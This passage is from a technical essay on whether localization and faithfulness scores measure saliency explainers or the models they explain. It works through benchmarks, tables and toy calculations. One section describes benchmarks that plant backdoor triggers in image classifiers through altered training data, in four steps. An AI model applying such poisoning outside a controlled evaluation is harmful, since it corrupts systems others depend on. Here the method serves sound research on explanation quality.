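If a model uses the marker, a faithful map of it scores 0, which Wang and Wang call unfair to the explanation. An unfaithful map can score 1 by highlighting the lesion, which hides the shortcut. A low score doesn't show whether the model or the explainer is at fault. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of explainable language models, attributes this point to Gilpin and colleagues.

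The last two columns contain the same number of correct verdicts, so the table gives no general reason to say that localization measures the model rather than the explainer. The score gives a correct verdict on the model whenever the explainer is faithful, and on the explainer whenever the model uses the lesion. Using the score to judge either one therefore requires knowing whether the other meets its condition.

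The same holds for averages over many images. Let p be the share of images in which the model uses the lesion, and q the share in which the explainer is right, whichever object the model used. Then:

average score = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

| | Model uses lesion in 80% | Model uses lesion in 50% | Model uses lesion in 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainer right in 90% | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Explainer right in 60% | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.44 |

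The localization score differs between the best and worst models by 0.48 with the better explainer but by only 0.12 with the weaker one, so localization is a poor measure of the model unless the explainer is good. In the right-hand column, the better explainer scores lower (0.26 against 0.44) because it more often shows that the model uses the marker, so a researcher who picked explainers by localization would pick the worse one.

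### How a test for finding objects became a test for explanations

Scoring explanations by location has a history in weakly supervised object localization, where researchers train a network only on whole-image labels, such as "heron", and then try to use the network to locate the heron. This saves the cost of having people outline the objects in every training image.

Class activation mapping, which Zhou and colleagues published in 2016, was an influential solution. The last convolutional layer of an image network produces a set of coarse grids F₁, F₂ and so on, each with high values where the network detected some pattern. The network averages each grid to a single number, and a class score is a weighted sum of those numbers (plus a constant):

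score = w₁ · mean(F₁) + w₂ · mean(F₂) + …

Adding first and averaging afterwards gives the same result, so the score is also the mean of a single combined grid:

M = w₁F₁ + w₂F₂ + …

The class activation map is M enlarged to the size of the image. Its bright cells raised the score for "heron", and they usually lie on the heron. A later method, Grad-CAM, replaces each weight with the average gradient of the class score with respect to that grid, and sets negative values in the combined grid to zero. Using gradients lets it work on many more kinds of network, and it became one of the standard explainers.

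M thus shows both where the object is and which parts of the grid raised the score. This attribution of the score is exact for grid cells but not for pixels, because each cell depends on a wide area of the image.

The part of an image that a network uses to classify an object can differ from the area the object covers. A network may recognize a heron by its head alone. A good explanation would then highlight the head. Someone who wants to find objects, however, has reason to spread the map over the whole bird, as IoU requires, even though the network didn't use the body.

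*Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (Choe et al., 2020) re-examined the progress the field had reported since 2016. It pointed out that image labels alone do not determine where an object is, and that researchers had in practice used location labels to tune cut-offs and other settings. When every method got the same small set of location labels for tuning, the newer methods did not clearly improve on the original class activation maps. A simple model trained directly on those few labels did better than all of them. Saliency benchmarks that use IoU have the same problem because someone has to choose the cut-off. In the X-ray example, that choice moved the score from 0.43 to 0.71.

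### Changing the model and keeping the explainer

In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter and colleagues kept Grad-CAM as the explainer and changed how they trained the model. They used a ResNet-50 network to sort 3,064 MRI images of brain tumours, taken from 233 patients, into three tumour types.

The baseline network learned only to classify, while the other also had a consistency objective. For each training image, the procedure makes a cropped and possibly flipped copy and computes Grad-CAM maps for both. It rewards the network if the copy's map matches the original's map when that map is cropped and flipped the same way, and penalizes it if the copy's map resembles those of other images. Training does not use tumour outlines.

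Akter and colleagues tested both networks in five rounds, each time on patients that the network had not seen.

| Measure | Baseline | With consistency objective | Better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.63% | 94.87% | Higher |
| Pointing game | 27.24% | 36.02% | Higher |
| Relevance mass accuracy | 11.17% | 18.01% | Higher |
| Insertion | 0.73 | 0.78 | Higher |
| Deletion | 0.36 | 0.41 | Lower |
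| IROF | 0.57 | 0.57 | Higher |

The last three rows are faithfulness tests, which restore or remove parts of the image in the order the map ranks them and track the model's output. Grad-CAM was the explainer for both networks, so the rise of almost nine percentage points in the pointing game must come from the change in the model during training. It would be a mistake to report that rise as progress in explanation.

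The disagreement between the faithfulness tests is weak, though Akter and colleagues stress it. Insertion and deletion scores each moved by 0.05, less than their standard deviation across the five rounds (0.06 to 0.07). The pointing game score moved by about twice its standard deviation of four points. The results therefore fit a clear gain in localization with no detectable change in faithfulness. All runs used one random seed, so they do not show how much the scores would vary if the same networks were retrained.

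The gain also does not prove that the new network relies more on tumours. The consistency objective acts directly on the Grad-CAM maps, so the network may have learned to produce tidier maps while using much the same evidence. Some of that evidence may lie outside the tumour. Wallis and Buvat found in 2022 that a model can predict the tumour type in this dataset from other cues, such as the surrounding anatomy and the choice of image slice.

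In the most striking case, the baseline network classified about 95% of pituitary tumours correctly, but the brightest point of the map fell inside the tumour only 7% of the time. These maps still had the best scores of any tumour type on two of the three faithfulness tests, with 0.07 for deletion and 0.91 for IROF. One would expect these results if the model used the area around the tumour and the maps showed this faithfully.

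Other explanations are possible. Pituitary maps also had the worst insertion score (0.43), and all three results would follow if the network stopped predicting a pituitary tumour whenever much of the image was missing. Grad-CAM's grid may also be too coarse. At this image size it has 12 by 12 cells, each covering 32 by 32 pixels, so a small tumour may not fill even one cell. Akter and colleagues do not claim to know whether the network used cues outside the tumour.

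### Varying both the model and the explainer

Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, ask whether larger models have better explanations. They follow the practice that Jin and colleagues oppose, defining explanation quality as agreement between a map and an expert's mask. They state that they are not measuring usefulness to people.

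They tested 11 image classifiers, with between 7 million and 303 million parameters, on three datasets. Two contain chest X-rays, one for COVID-19 infection and one for pneumothorax (air around a collapsed lung), and the third contains photographs of cats and dogs. They trained each classifier three times on each dataset and used five explainers to produce maps for 200 test images from each run. Smaller models often scored as high as larger ones or higher.

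The table gives the range of relevance rank accuracy over all pairs of model and explainer. The chance level is the average share of the image that the masks cover. AUC measures how well a classifier separates two classes, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation.

| Dataset | Classifiers' AUC | Chance level | Relevance rank accuracy | Best score as a multiple of chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
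| COVID-19 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.181 | 0.195–0.377 | 2.1 |
| Pets | 0.85–1.00 | 0.297 | 0.293–0.458 | 1.5 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.77–0.87 | 0.014 | 0.009–0.033 | 2.4 |

Cedro and Chlebus describe the pneumothorax scores as near zero and note that such small masks can lower them. Relative to the score a random ranking would get, the best pneumothorax map did slightly better than the best maps on the other two datasets. Many of the pet scores look far higher but are only a little above chance.

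A similar problem affects the metric they propose, dual-polarity precision. It averages the share of positive relevance that falls inside the mask and the share of negative relevance that falls outside. They give Grad-CAM, which produces only positive relevance, a baseline of 0. But an evenly grey Grad-CAM map would still have some relevance inside the mask and would score about 0.15 on the pet photographs. The actual Grad-CAM scores there ranged from 0.155 to 0.225, a much smaller margin over 0.15 than over 0.

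Cedro and Chlebus also interpret the low pneumothorax scores in two ways that are hard to reconcile. By their definition, the explanations are of low quality. But they also suggest that the models may rely on cues outside the marked regions. That inference is sound only if the maps correctly show which regions the models used, in which case the explanations are good and the problem lies in the models.

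Cedro and Chlebus's tables can also be used to check how much localization depends on the model. Jia and colleagues' bird scores vary mostly between models, but the same calculation gives a different result for Cedro and Chlebus's relevance rank scores.

| Source of variation | Birds (Jia and colleagues) | COVID-19 | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 69% | 9% | 30% |
| Explainer | 4% | 65% | 37% |
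| Particular pairings | 27% | 26% | 33% |

On the COVID-19 images, localization depended mainly on the explainer. One likely reason is that Cedro and Chlebus used a more varied set of explainers than Jia and colleagues, including a method that swaps patches between images and measures how much the model's performance drops. That method had the highest average on the COVID-19 images (0.32) and the lowest on the pets (also 0.32, but with a higher chance level). The two studies also used different localization formulas, so the shares are only roughly comparable. They still show that localization doesn't always measure the model, since the result depends on which models and explainers are being compared.

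Even where the model affects localization scores, the scores need not reflect how well the model does its task. On the pet photographs, the largest model, a vision transformer, separated the classes almost perfectly (AUC 1.00), and its relevance rank accuracy averaged 0.322 over the five explainers. A network pretrained on chest X-rays averaged slightly higher, at 0.332, although its AUC was only 0.85 and it never fully converged.

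### Changing the explainer and keeping the models

Jin and colleagues used the opposite design for their own data. They trained five networks, which differed only in their random starting weights, to grade brain tumours from MRI scans. The networks' average accuracy was 0.89. Sixteen post-hoc explainers each produced maps for the same 74 test scans on all five networks, giving 370 maps per explainer. The localization score was the share of important features that fell inside the tumour outline.

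The explainers were all tested on the same networks and scans, so differences in their localization scores did not measure the model, but they did not measure the explainers' faithfulness either. Five explainers, including LIME and Guided GradCAM, had nearly the same faithfulness (0.48 to 0.53 on a test that gradually removes features) but different localization scores. Jin and colleagues also found that explainers with higher localization scores produced more maps that looked right when the prediction was wrong.

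The original study, *Guidelines and evaluation of clinical explainable AI in medical image analysis* (2023), also applied the same explainers to a knee task, on which the models' accuracy was only about 0.70. Comparing the two tasks would not isolate the effect of a weaker model on localization, because the scans, the anatomy and the marked regions also differ, and any of them could explain a difference in scores. A cleaner test would weaken the brain model, for instance by training it on fewer scans, and keep the test scans, outlines and explainers the same.

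## When can a localization score test an explanation?

Toolkits and surveys still list localization among the metrics for explanations. Many researchers who use it know Jin and colleagues' objection but have reasons for keeping the score. Some have built benchmarks to try to overcome the objection.

### Why researchers keep the score

Quantus, a software library for scoring explanations, includes localization as one category of metric alongside faithfulness and robustness. In its *User guidelines*, the developers argue that most metrics start from what users expect of an explanation, and users expect it to focus on the important object. They warn that if the model does not use that object, the localization score may be low regardless of the explanation's quality. They also warn that no single metric can settle how good an explainer is.

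Two guides for scientists list the same five properties: localization, faithfulness, robustness, complexity and randomization. Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023), in *Finding the right XAI method*, apply the list to networks that assign dates to maps of global temperature. Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, apply it to satellite images. They point out that in the extreme case where forest fills the whole image, its outline contains every pixel, so the share of top-ranked pixels inside the outline is 1 for any explanation map.

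*Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), gives a fuller defence. It proposes that developers of medical AI check four things in order: consistency (robustness), plausibility, fidelity (faithfulness) and usefulness. It takes the point of view of clinicians and argues that an explanation that does not match what experts see may offer little insight, however closely it reflects the model. The order also saves money, because developers can compute the first three scores from existing data, and only methods that pass those checks would go on to the study with medical professionals that testing usefulness requires.

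Lago and colleagues distinguish plausibility from faithfulness. Their example, which resembles the hospital marker, is a classifier that separates sick from healthy patients using patient information in the image background. They therefore want developers to assess the two properties independently. But the order of their assessments creates a problem in this case. A faithful explainer of the flawed classifier would fail the plausibility check, so the clinicians who could have spotted the flaw would never see its maps. Lago and colleagues set no passing threshold, so a developer could avoid this by treating low plausibility as a reason to investigate the model.

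Lago and colleagues illustrate the framework with 150 synthetic mammograms, half of which contain one lesion at a known position. Maps from one explainer, Ablation CAM, overlapped with the lesions more than maps from another, Eigen CAM. But knowing where a lesion is doesn't show which parts of the image the lesion detector used. The detector had also been trained on larger lesions than those in the test, to make its performance vary, so some maps may have missed a lesion because the detector did.

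### The condition that would justify it

According to Bommer and colleagues, an exact correct answer for an explanation requires either perfect knowledge of how the model handles its input or a carefully engineered model. A localization test requires only that experimenters know the region the model uses is the one people marked. In the four-case X-ray table, only the two rows in which the model uses the lesion meet this requirement, so if a map in those rows misses the lesion, the error is in the explainer.

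The formula for the average score, pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), shows how strict this condition is. If the model always uses the lesion (p = 1), the score is simply q, the explainer's accuracy. With p = 0.9, explainers that are right in 90% and 60% of images score 0.82 and 0.58. The gap shrinks from 0.30 to 0.24, but the better explainer still scores higher, as it does whenever p is above one half. Ranking explainers therefore doesn't require the model to use the lesion in every image.

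That tolerance disappears if an explainer favours the lesion. At p = 0.9, an explainer that always highlighted the lesion would score 1 despite being right in only 90% of images, while an explainer that was right in 95% of images, whichever object the model used, would score 0.86. At p = 1, always highlighting the lesion would be right every time without depending on the model. A good benchmark therefore also needs a marked region that an explainer cannot find without the model.

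### Questions that pick out one object

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) uses questions about computer-generated scenes. Software places three to ten simple solids at random on a plain grey surface and records the position, colour, size, shape and material of each. It then generates questions about a single object, such as what material the tiny cyan sphere is made of, and marks that object's pixels as the target. Different questions about the same scene can have different targets, so an explainer cannot find the target from the image alone.

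Arras and colleagues trained a network to answer such questions. It answered 98.2% of the 39,761 simple questions correctly, and they scored explanations only for those correct answers. The table gives the relevance mass accuracy of five explainers, first for the target object and then for all the objects in the scene together. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Samek helped to develop, passes the output score back through the network and divides it among the inputs at each layer. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a baseline image, such as a blank one, to the real image. Guided Backpropagation passes gradients back through the network and discards negative signals along the way.

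| Explainer | Target object | All objects | Target object, large targets only |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Plain gradient | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.29 |

The software ensures that the answer is a property of the target and that the grey surface is the same in every scene, but Arras and colleagues have to assume that the network used only the target. They concede that it might use a shadow to recognize a shape. It might also use the other objects, if only to rule them out.

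This assumption matters more for some comparisons than for others. Grad-CAM put 68% of its relevance outside every object, on a surface that contains no useful information apart from shadows. That is strong evidence against its maps, though the scores for large targets suggest that Grad-CAM's coarse grid is part of the problem. LRP and Integrated Gradients both put almost all their relevance on objects and differ mainly in how much falls on objects other than the target (0.11 for LRP and 0.26 for Integrated Gradients). If the network did use those other objects, Integrated Gradients might be more faithful than LRP.

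To check the assumption, Arras and colleagues looked separately at questions about colour, which the network can answer only by looking at the target object. The scores of the three best explainers changed by at most 0.02, and the researchers concluded that the network mainly uses the target whatever the question. But this check relies on the same maps that the benchmark is supposed to test. A direct check would be to recolour the target or delete the other objects and see whether the network's answer changed.

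The scores are also best cases, because Arras and colleagues chose each explainer's settings on the benchmark itself. Integrated Gradients scored 0.71, but it would have scored 0.27 with the black baseline image that its inventors used. The model still affects the scores, since LRP's score rose from 0.85 to 0.90 on the questions that the network answered most confidently.

### Networks cut off from part of the image

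In another approach, the grid pointing game (GridPG), experimenters arrange four photographs of different classes in a square, choosing ones that the network classifies with at least 99% confidence. They then use the explanation method to map the evidence for one class. The score is the share of positive relevance that falls on the photograph of that class. A perfect map scores 1, and one that spreads relevance evenly over the grid scores 0.25.

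GridPG assumes that the other three photographs contain no evidence for the class. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) shows a grid with two dog breeds, where the map for one dog also highlights the other. The dogs share features such as fur, and the network processes the whole grid, so the map may be correct.

*Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022) addresses this problem by changing the network. In DiFull, each photograph passes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own classification head, the final part of the network that turns features into class scores. Pixels in the other photographs cannot affect that head's output, so any relevance assigned to them is certainly wrong. The top-left and bottom-right photographs show the same class, which helps detect explainers that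 highlight a class wherever it appears. DiPart keeps the separate heads but shares the convolutional layers, so pixels from neighbouring photographs can still have some influence.

Integrated Gradients, applied at the input pixels, scored little above the chance level of 0.25 in GridPG but close to 1 in DiFull. An experimenter with only the GridPG result might have dismissed the method for highlighting regions that could not affect the output, but the DiFull result shows that it does not do this. Grad-CAM scored lower in DiFull than in GridPG. It gives each grid of features one weight for the whole picture, so it highlighted both photographs of the repeated class, although only one could affect the output. A map that divided its relevance equally between the two would score 0.5.

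The guarantee covers only pixels outside the correct photograph. A map that highlighted that photograph evenly, or only its empty sky, would score 1, so Rao and colleagues call DiFull a necessary but not sufficient test. Gradient methods also pass it almost automatically, since the gradient for a disconnected pixel is zero. Anyone who uses the result to choose an explainer for an ordinary network also assumes that explainers behave the same way there.

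LRP did best in GridPG as well as in CLEVR-XAI, but Rao and colleagues also found that its results depend heavily on how it treats evidence against a class. Versions that gave positive and negative contributions nearly equal weight localized poorly, while those that favoured positive contributions did well. Arras and colleagues likewise got their best results from a rule that counts only positive contributions. A high localization score can therefore come from leaving out part of what the network computed.

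### Planted triggers

A backdoor is a hidden rule that someone plants in a network by tampering with its training data. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, use backdoors to create a known reason for a prediction:

1. They add a trigger, such as a faint watermark, to some training images and change the labels of those images to a target class.
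2. They retrain the network, which learns to output the target class when the trigger is present and the true class when it is absent.
3. They add the trigger to a test image and ask an explainer which pixels led to the target class.
4. They replace the top-ranked pixels with those of the clean image and check whether the network still outputs the target class.

They also compute the share of the trigger that the top-ranked pixels cover. If the number of top-ranked pixels equals the number of pixels in the trigger, this score has the same formula as relevance rank accuracy.

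The clean and altered test images differ only in the trigger, so if the output switches to the target class, the trigger caused the switch. The output switched in up to 100% of cases. Yang and colleagues then compared nine explainers on three sets of images. Methods that score individual pixels by their gradients generally located the trigger better than Grad-CAM and a related method did.

Yang and colleagues have to assume that the network uses the whole trigger. If the network can recognize the trigger from a quarter of it, a faithful map may highlight only that quarter and score 0.25. This would fit their finding that making the trigger more visible did not help explainers find it. They suggest that a clear trigger is easier to learn and requires less fine-tuning of the network's weights. The network may also be able to recognize a conspicuous trigger from a small piece of it.

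### When the model finds another route

Planting a known feature in the data is not enough to make a localization score a test of the explanation. The clearest evidence comes from graph neural networks, which classify structures of linked nodes such as molecules. Researchers often attach a small pattern (a motif) to a random graph, let the motif determine the label, and score explainers by how well they locate it.

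Suppose half of the graphs contain a "house" of five nodes and the other half a ring of five. A network can learn to detect rings and to output "house" whenever it finds none. This default answer comes from the network's bias term, a constant that it adds regardless of the input. The network will classify every graph correctly without using the house. If each graph has 25 nodes, a faithful explainer could score 1 on the ring graphs but only about 0.2, the chance level, on the house graphs, for an average of 0.6. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) recounts this problem, which Faber and colleagues described in 2021.

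Faber and colleagues described other pitfalls. A trivial rule, such as highlighting the nearest nodes, may find the motif without depending on the network. A badly trained network may not use the motif, and the low score then wrongly counts against the explainer. They concluded that researchers should keep using synthetic data but design it better, and they offered three datasets that aim to avoid these problems. Backdoor tests avoid the bias problem differently. The network gives the true class for the same image without the trigger, so the target class cannot be its default answer.

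A network may also need only part of the motif. The house consists of a square and a triangle, and *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) reports that either shape alone led to the correct prediction in nearly all cases. If the network uses just the triangle, a perfectly faithful explanation covers three of the five nodes and has an IoU of 0.6. The paper proposes searching for the smallest motif that works for the trained network being explained and using that as the correct answer. *BAGEL* (2022), another graph benchmark, notes more generally that it is not always clear whether a model used the supposed ground truth.

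Later work has addressed only part of this criticism. *B-XAIC Dataset* (2025) replaces planted motifs with seven tasks on real molecules, where known chemistry determines which atoms and bonds matter. This makes the data more realistic, but a network may still use something other than those atoms and bonds to predict the label. *B-cos GNNs* (2026) acknowledges that many graph benchmarks have trivial solutions or redundant correct answers, and selects datasets that a network cannot solve without using the graph's structure. One of these datasets has houses in one class and rings in the other, and the motif counts as the exact reason for the label. A network can solve it by detecting only rings, which still uses the graph's structure, so this selection does not rule out the bias problem.

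*Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (2026) compares four explainers on planted patterns before applying them to breast cancer data. Its networks reached perfect test accuracy, so the paper infers that differences in the explainers' scores come from the explainers and not from prediction errors. This limited inference is sound, since all four explained the same networks. But perfect accuracy does not show that a network used the whole planted pattern, so the highest-scoring explainer may not be the most faithful.

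### What to establish about the model first

Before anyone reads a localization score as a score for the explainer, they should test the model without using an explainer. For the X-ray classifier, that means four checks:

1. Replace the lesion with healthy tissue and leave everything else alone. The prediction should change.
2. Keep the lesion and replace everything else, including the corner, with parts of other patients' X-rays. The prediction should stay the same. Because a model may output one class by default, the experimenter has to run these two checks separately for each class whose explanations they want to score. A prediction of "no lesion" has no marked region, so localization cannot test its explanation.
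3. Remove parts of the lesion to see how much of it the model needs. If a part is enough, the score should penalize relevance outside the lesion but not gaps inside it.
4. Score a map that does not depend on the model, such as a random one, which Quantus recommends as a control, or the output of an edge detector. If it does well, the benchmark is too easy to guess.

The experimenter should then compute the score only on images that pass the first two checks. Such edits are much easier with synthetic data. In the FunnyBirds benchmark, for example, experimenters can remove a bird's parts one at a time. With real X-rays, an edit may leave traces that affect the model's prediction, so a changed prediction is weaker evidence.

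Passing these checks justifies ranking explainers for that model and that kind of image. The ranking may not hold elsewhere. For example, Grad-CAM came last in CLEVR-XAI but was among the better methods in GridPG when Rao and colleagues applied it to the last convolutional layer.

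## Do faithfulness scores measure only the explanation?

Faithfulness tests record how a model's output responds to changes in the input, so experimenters do not need to know which region the model uses, as they do for localization scores. But that response also depends on how confident the model is, how many features it uses and how damaged inputs affect it.

### How removal tests work

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, defined the two most popular tests for images, deletion and insertion. To compute a deletion score, an experimenter does the following:

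1. Rank the pixels from brightest to darkest on the saliency map.
2. Replace them with a constant value in that order, a few at a time, and record the model's probability for the predicted class after each step.
3. Plot the probability against the share of pixels removed and compute the area under the curve.

A small area is good because it means the prediction depended on the pixels the map ranked highest. Insertion starts from a heavily blurred copy and restores the real pixels in the same order, so a large area is good.

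Removing one pixel often changes little because its neighbours carry almost the same information. *IROF* (Rieger and Hansen, 2020) therefore removes whole regions. It cuts the image into segments, ranks them by average relevance and replaces them one by one with the dataset's mean colour. After each replacement, it divides the model's class probability by the probability for the original image. The score is the area above the resulting curve, so higher is better.

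### Equally good explanations with different scores

Suppose classifiers A and B each base a prediction on many regions of an X-ray, all contributing equally. Removing regions then lowers the predicted probability linearly, from 0.95 to 0.05 for A and from 0.60 to 0.05 for B. Every ranking of the regions is equally good, so neither model's map can be better than the other's.

| | Model A | Model B |
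|---|---|---|
| Probability at the start | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Probability at the end | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Deletion area (lower is better) | 0.50 | 0.325 |
| Area after dividing by the starting probability | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Area after rescaling the start to 1 and the end to 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Model B looks much better explained only because it was less confident initially. This effect could also account for the results of Akter and colleagues. Their retrained network's insertion and deletion areas were both 0.05 higher, as they would be if it gave higher probabilities at every step.

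In *Normalized AOPC*, Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) show that the number of features a model uses also affects faithfulness scores. They examine a standard metric, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), which is the average drop in a model's output as an experimenter removes features one at a time. They compare two linear models with four inputs. Both models output 1 when every input is present, and each input's exact contribution is known, so the explanations are perfect.

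| Contributions, largest first | Total drop after 1, 2, 3 and 4 removals | Average drop (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.75 |
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1, 0.0 | 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.90 |

The second model scores higher because it relies mostly on one input. That may be a desirable property, but it belongs to the model.

This also happens in real language models. On short Yelp reviews, the highest average drop that any ranking of the words could produce was about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be close to perfect for the first model but poor for the second. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading conferences and journals that had compared such scores across models.

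### What normalization fixes and what it leaves

Edin and colleagues rescale each score by the best and worst scores possible for that model and input:

normalized score = (score − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

Both linear models then score 1. Finding the exact limits means trying every order of removal, about 479 million for a 12-word text. For longer texts, Edin and colleagues use a search that keeps only the most promising orders at each step. This search took about ten minutes for a 512-token text with a small model, and for one dataset it had to keep 200 times as many orders as for the others.

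They applied this to twelve language models and eight explainers. Averaged over their five main datasets and both directions of removal, the rank correlation between raw and normalized scores was 0.69 for models and 0.91 for explainers. Normalization thus changed the ranking of models much more than the ranking of explainers.

Normalization does not make the scores fully comparable, as two of the paper's other toy models show. Each model has two pairs of inputs, one worth 0.7 and the other 0.3. In the "or" model, a pair counts if either of its inputs is present, and in the "and" model only if both are. Removing inputs in random order gives an average normalized score of 0.33 on the "or" model and 0.67 on the "and" model, so a score of 0.5 is better than chance on the "or" model but worse than chance on the "and" model.

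Differences that remain after normalization are also hard to interpret. For two models trained on film reviews, the best explainer had normalized scores of 0.75 and 0.44. Edin and colleagues suspect that the second model combines words in ways that current explainers do not capture, but they did not test this.

IROF uses a simpler normalization, dividing by the starting probability, which removes less of the model's influence on the score. Rieger and Hansen say it makes networks comparable. They found that more accurate networks had lower IROF scores and concluded that accuracy and interpretability may trade off. But a more accurate network may also be better at recognizing an object with pieces missing, in which case its probability falls slowly, lowering its score, however good the explanation is.

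The evaluation included random removal as a control, which helps show how fragile a network is. On a skin-disease classifier, random removal scored 19.2 and the best explainer scored 35.3. An edge detector that used no information about the network scored 30.3, slightly more than the explainer Integrated Gradients (29.2).

### The choice of replacement

Removing a pixel means replacing it with another value, and any replacement can mislead the model. For example, Petsiuk and colleagues note that a classifier may mistake an oval patch restored to a plain grey canvas for a balloon. They used a blurred canvas for insertion, partly because it gave every explainer a higher score. For deletion they used a constant value, because a good classifier can often fill in small blurred areas from their surroundings.

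Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, tested how much the choice of replacement matters. They kept one image network fixed and scored more than 15 explainers with different replacements, including zeros, average colours, random noise and shuffled pixels. The explainers' deletion ranking changed greatly with the replacement, so someone could choose a replacement that favours a particular explainer.

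They prove that this can happen even in a linear model, where the output is the sum of each pixel's value times its weight. Suppose one pixel has weight 3 and value 0.1, and another has weight 1 and value 0.9. Setting them to zero changes the output by 0.3 and 0.9, so the second pixel matters more. Adding random noise that averages 0.5 changes the output by 1.5 and 0.5 on average, so the first matters more. The best explainers therefore multiply weight by value when pixels are set to zero and use the weight alone when noise is added, and both rankings are correct because they measure the effects of different changes.

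The insertion ranking was more stable, but for a worrying reason. Insertion starts from an image unlike anything the network saw in training, and explainers got about 80% of their insertion scores while the images were still unlike the training images. The test therefore mostly favors maps that quickly make the image look normal again.

Picard and colleagues wanted a replacement that removes information without making the image unnatural, but no existing one did both well. Most existing replacements even led the network to predict a class confidently when they filled the whole image. Picard and colleagues instead optimized an image to leave the network's second-to-last layer inactive. This improves the trade-off for one network, but other networks would need different replacement images, so comparisons between networks would also involve different replacements.

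### Retraining on the damaged images

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proposed a different remedy, called ROAR (remove and retrain). Experimenters remove the pixels that the explainer ranks highest from every training and test image, train new networks on the damaged images and measure how far accuracy falls. The damaged test images now resemble the images the networks were trained on. A large fall in accuracy counts in favour of the explainer.

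ROAR's problem is that it never tests the original model on the damaged images. Suppose that in the X-ray data the lesion and the hospital marker each predict the diagnosis perfectly, and the original classifier uses only the marker. A faithful explainer highlights the marker. Once ROAR removes the marker, a new classifier can learn to use the lesion, so accuracy stays high and the faithful explainer gets a bad score. An explainer that highlighted both would get an excellent score, although the original classifier never used the lesion. The 2018 paper notes that accuracy may not fall until every redundant feature is gone.

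*GANMEX* (2020) concludes that ROAR indicates how well an explainer finds the key features of the dataset. A ROAR score is useful for learning what information the data contain, but it does not show what a particular model did.

Retraining also introduces new cues. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the new network can learn from the positions of the missing pixels. If the gaps trace the outline of a lesion, for instance, the network may be able to infer the diagnosis from their shape. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found that ROAR and a related test consistently favour blurry maps. Retraining is also slow. Rieger and Hansen estimated that using ROAR on the explainers in their study would take 241 days on eight graphics processors.

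### AXE: using only real cases

AXE, the method of Rawal and colleagues, needs neither damaged inputs nor a new version of the model. It is designed for tabular data and works as follows:

1. For one case, take the few inputs that the explanation ranks highest.
2. Find the cases in the dataset that are most similar on those inputs alone.
3. Check whether the model's predictions for these neighbours match its prediction for the original case.

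The score is the share of cases where the neighbour's prediction matches the original's. Suppose a model predicts "yes" whenever the first of two unrelated inputs is positive. If an explanation names the first input, the neighbours all have the same prediction as the original case, and the score is close to 1. If it names the second, the neighbours' predictions are mixed, and the score is about 0.5.

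The fairwashing tests of AXE used ten models that relied only on race or gender for real cases but on a harmless feature for the artificial inputs that LIME or SHAP generates. Two standard metrics that alter the inputs failed to rank the true explanation above a false one in three and seven of the ten tests, respectively. AXE scored the true explanation at least 0.955 every time and the false ones between 0.68 and 0.77. These tests were easy for AXE because a single input determined each prediction.

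The false explanations scored well above zero because neighbours often get the same prediction by chance. If a model predicts "no" 95% of the time, a useless explanation can score about 0.95, so AXE scores are not comparable between models with different rates of "yes" and "no".

A deeper limitation is that AXE uses only the model's predictions on real cases. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* recommends AXE for choosing between models that predict alike but work differently. But if two models make identical predictions on the dataset, AXE must give any explanation the same score for both. If two X-ray classifiers always gave the same diagnoses, AXE could not show that one uses the lesion and the other uses the marker.

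### Rebuilding the model from its explanation

In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) start from the idea that a good description of a model should let someone reproduce its predictions. They test four explainers for tabular data. A partial dependence plot (PDP) shows what the average prediction would be if every case had a given value of a feature. Accumulated local effects (ALE) produce similar curves from small changes close to the real data. SHAP and LIME assign a contribution to each feature in each case, which Selbæk and Hammer average into curves.

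This method predicts a new case by reading each feature's curve at that case's value and adding the readings to the average prediction. For example, if the average predicted risk is 0.30, a patient's age adds 0.10 and their blood pressure subtracts 0.05, the predicted risk is 0.35. The method fits only a constant, so further learning cannot make up for a poor explanation.

They used 13 real and 9 synthetic datasets and four kinds of black box: random forests, gradient boosting, neural networks and support vector machines. They compared the rebuilt predictions with both the black box's outputs and the true labels, on data the explainers had not seen. R² is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for predictions no better than a constant guess. The table shows averages over the real datasets, and the last column includes only the classification datasets.

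| Explainer | Agreement with the black box (R²) | The same after shuffling each curve's values (R²) | Agreement with the labels (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.80 | −0.42 | 0.895 |
| ALE | 0.71 | −0.74 | 0.870 |
| PDP | 0.70 | −0.65 | 0.890 |
| LIME | 0.54 | −0.22 | 0.845 |

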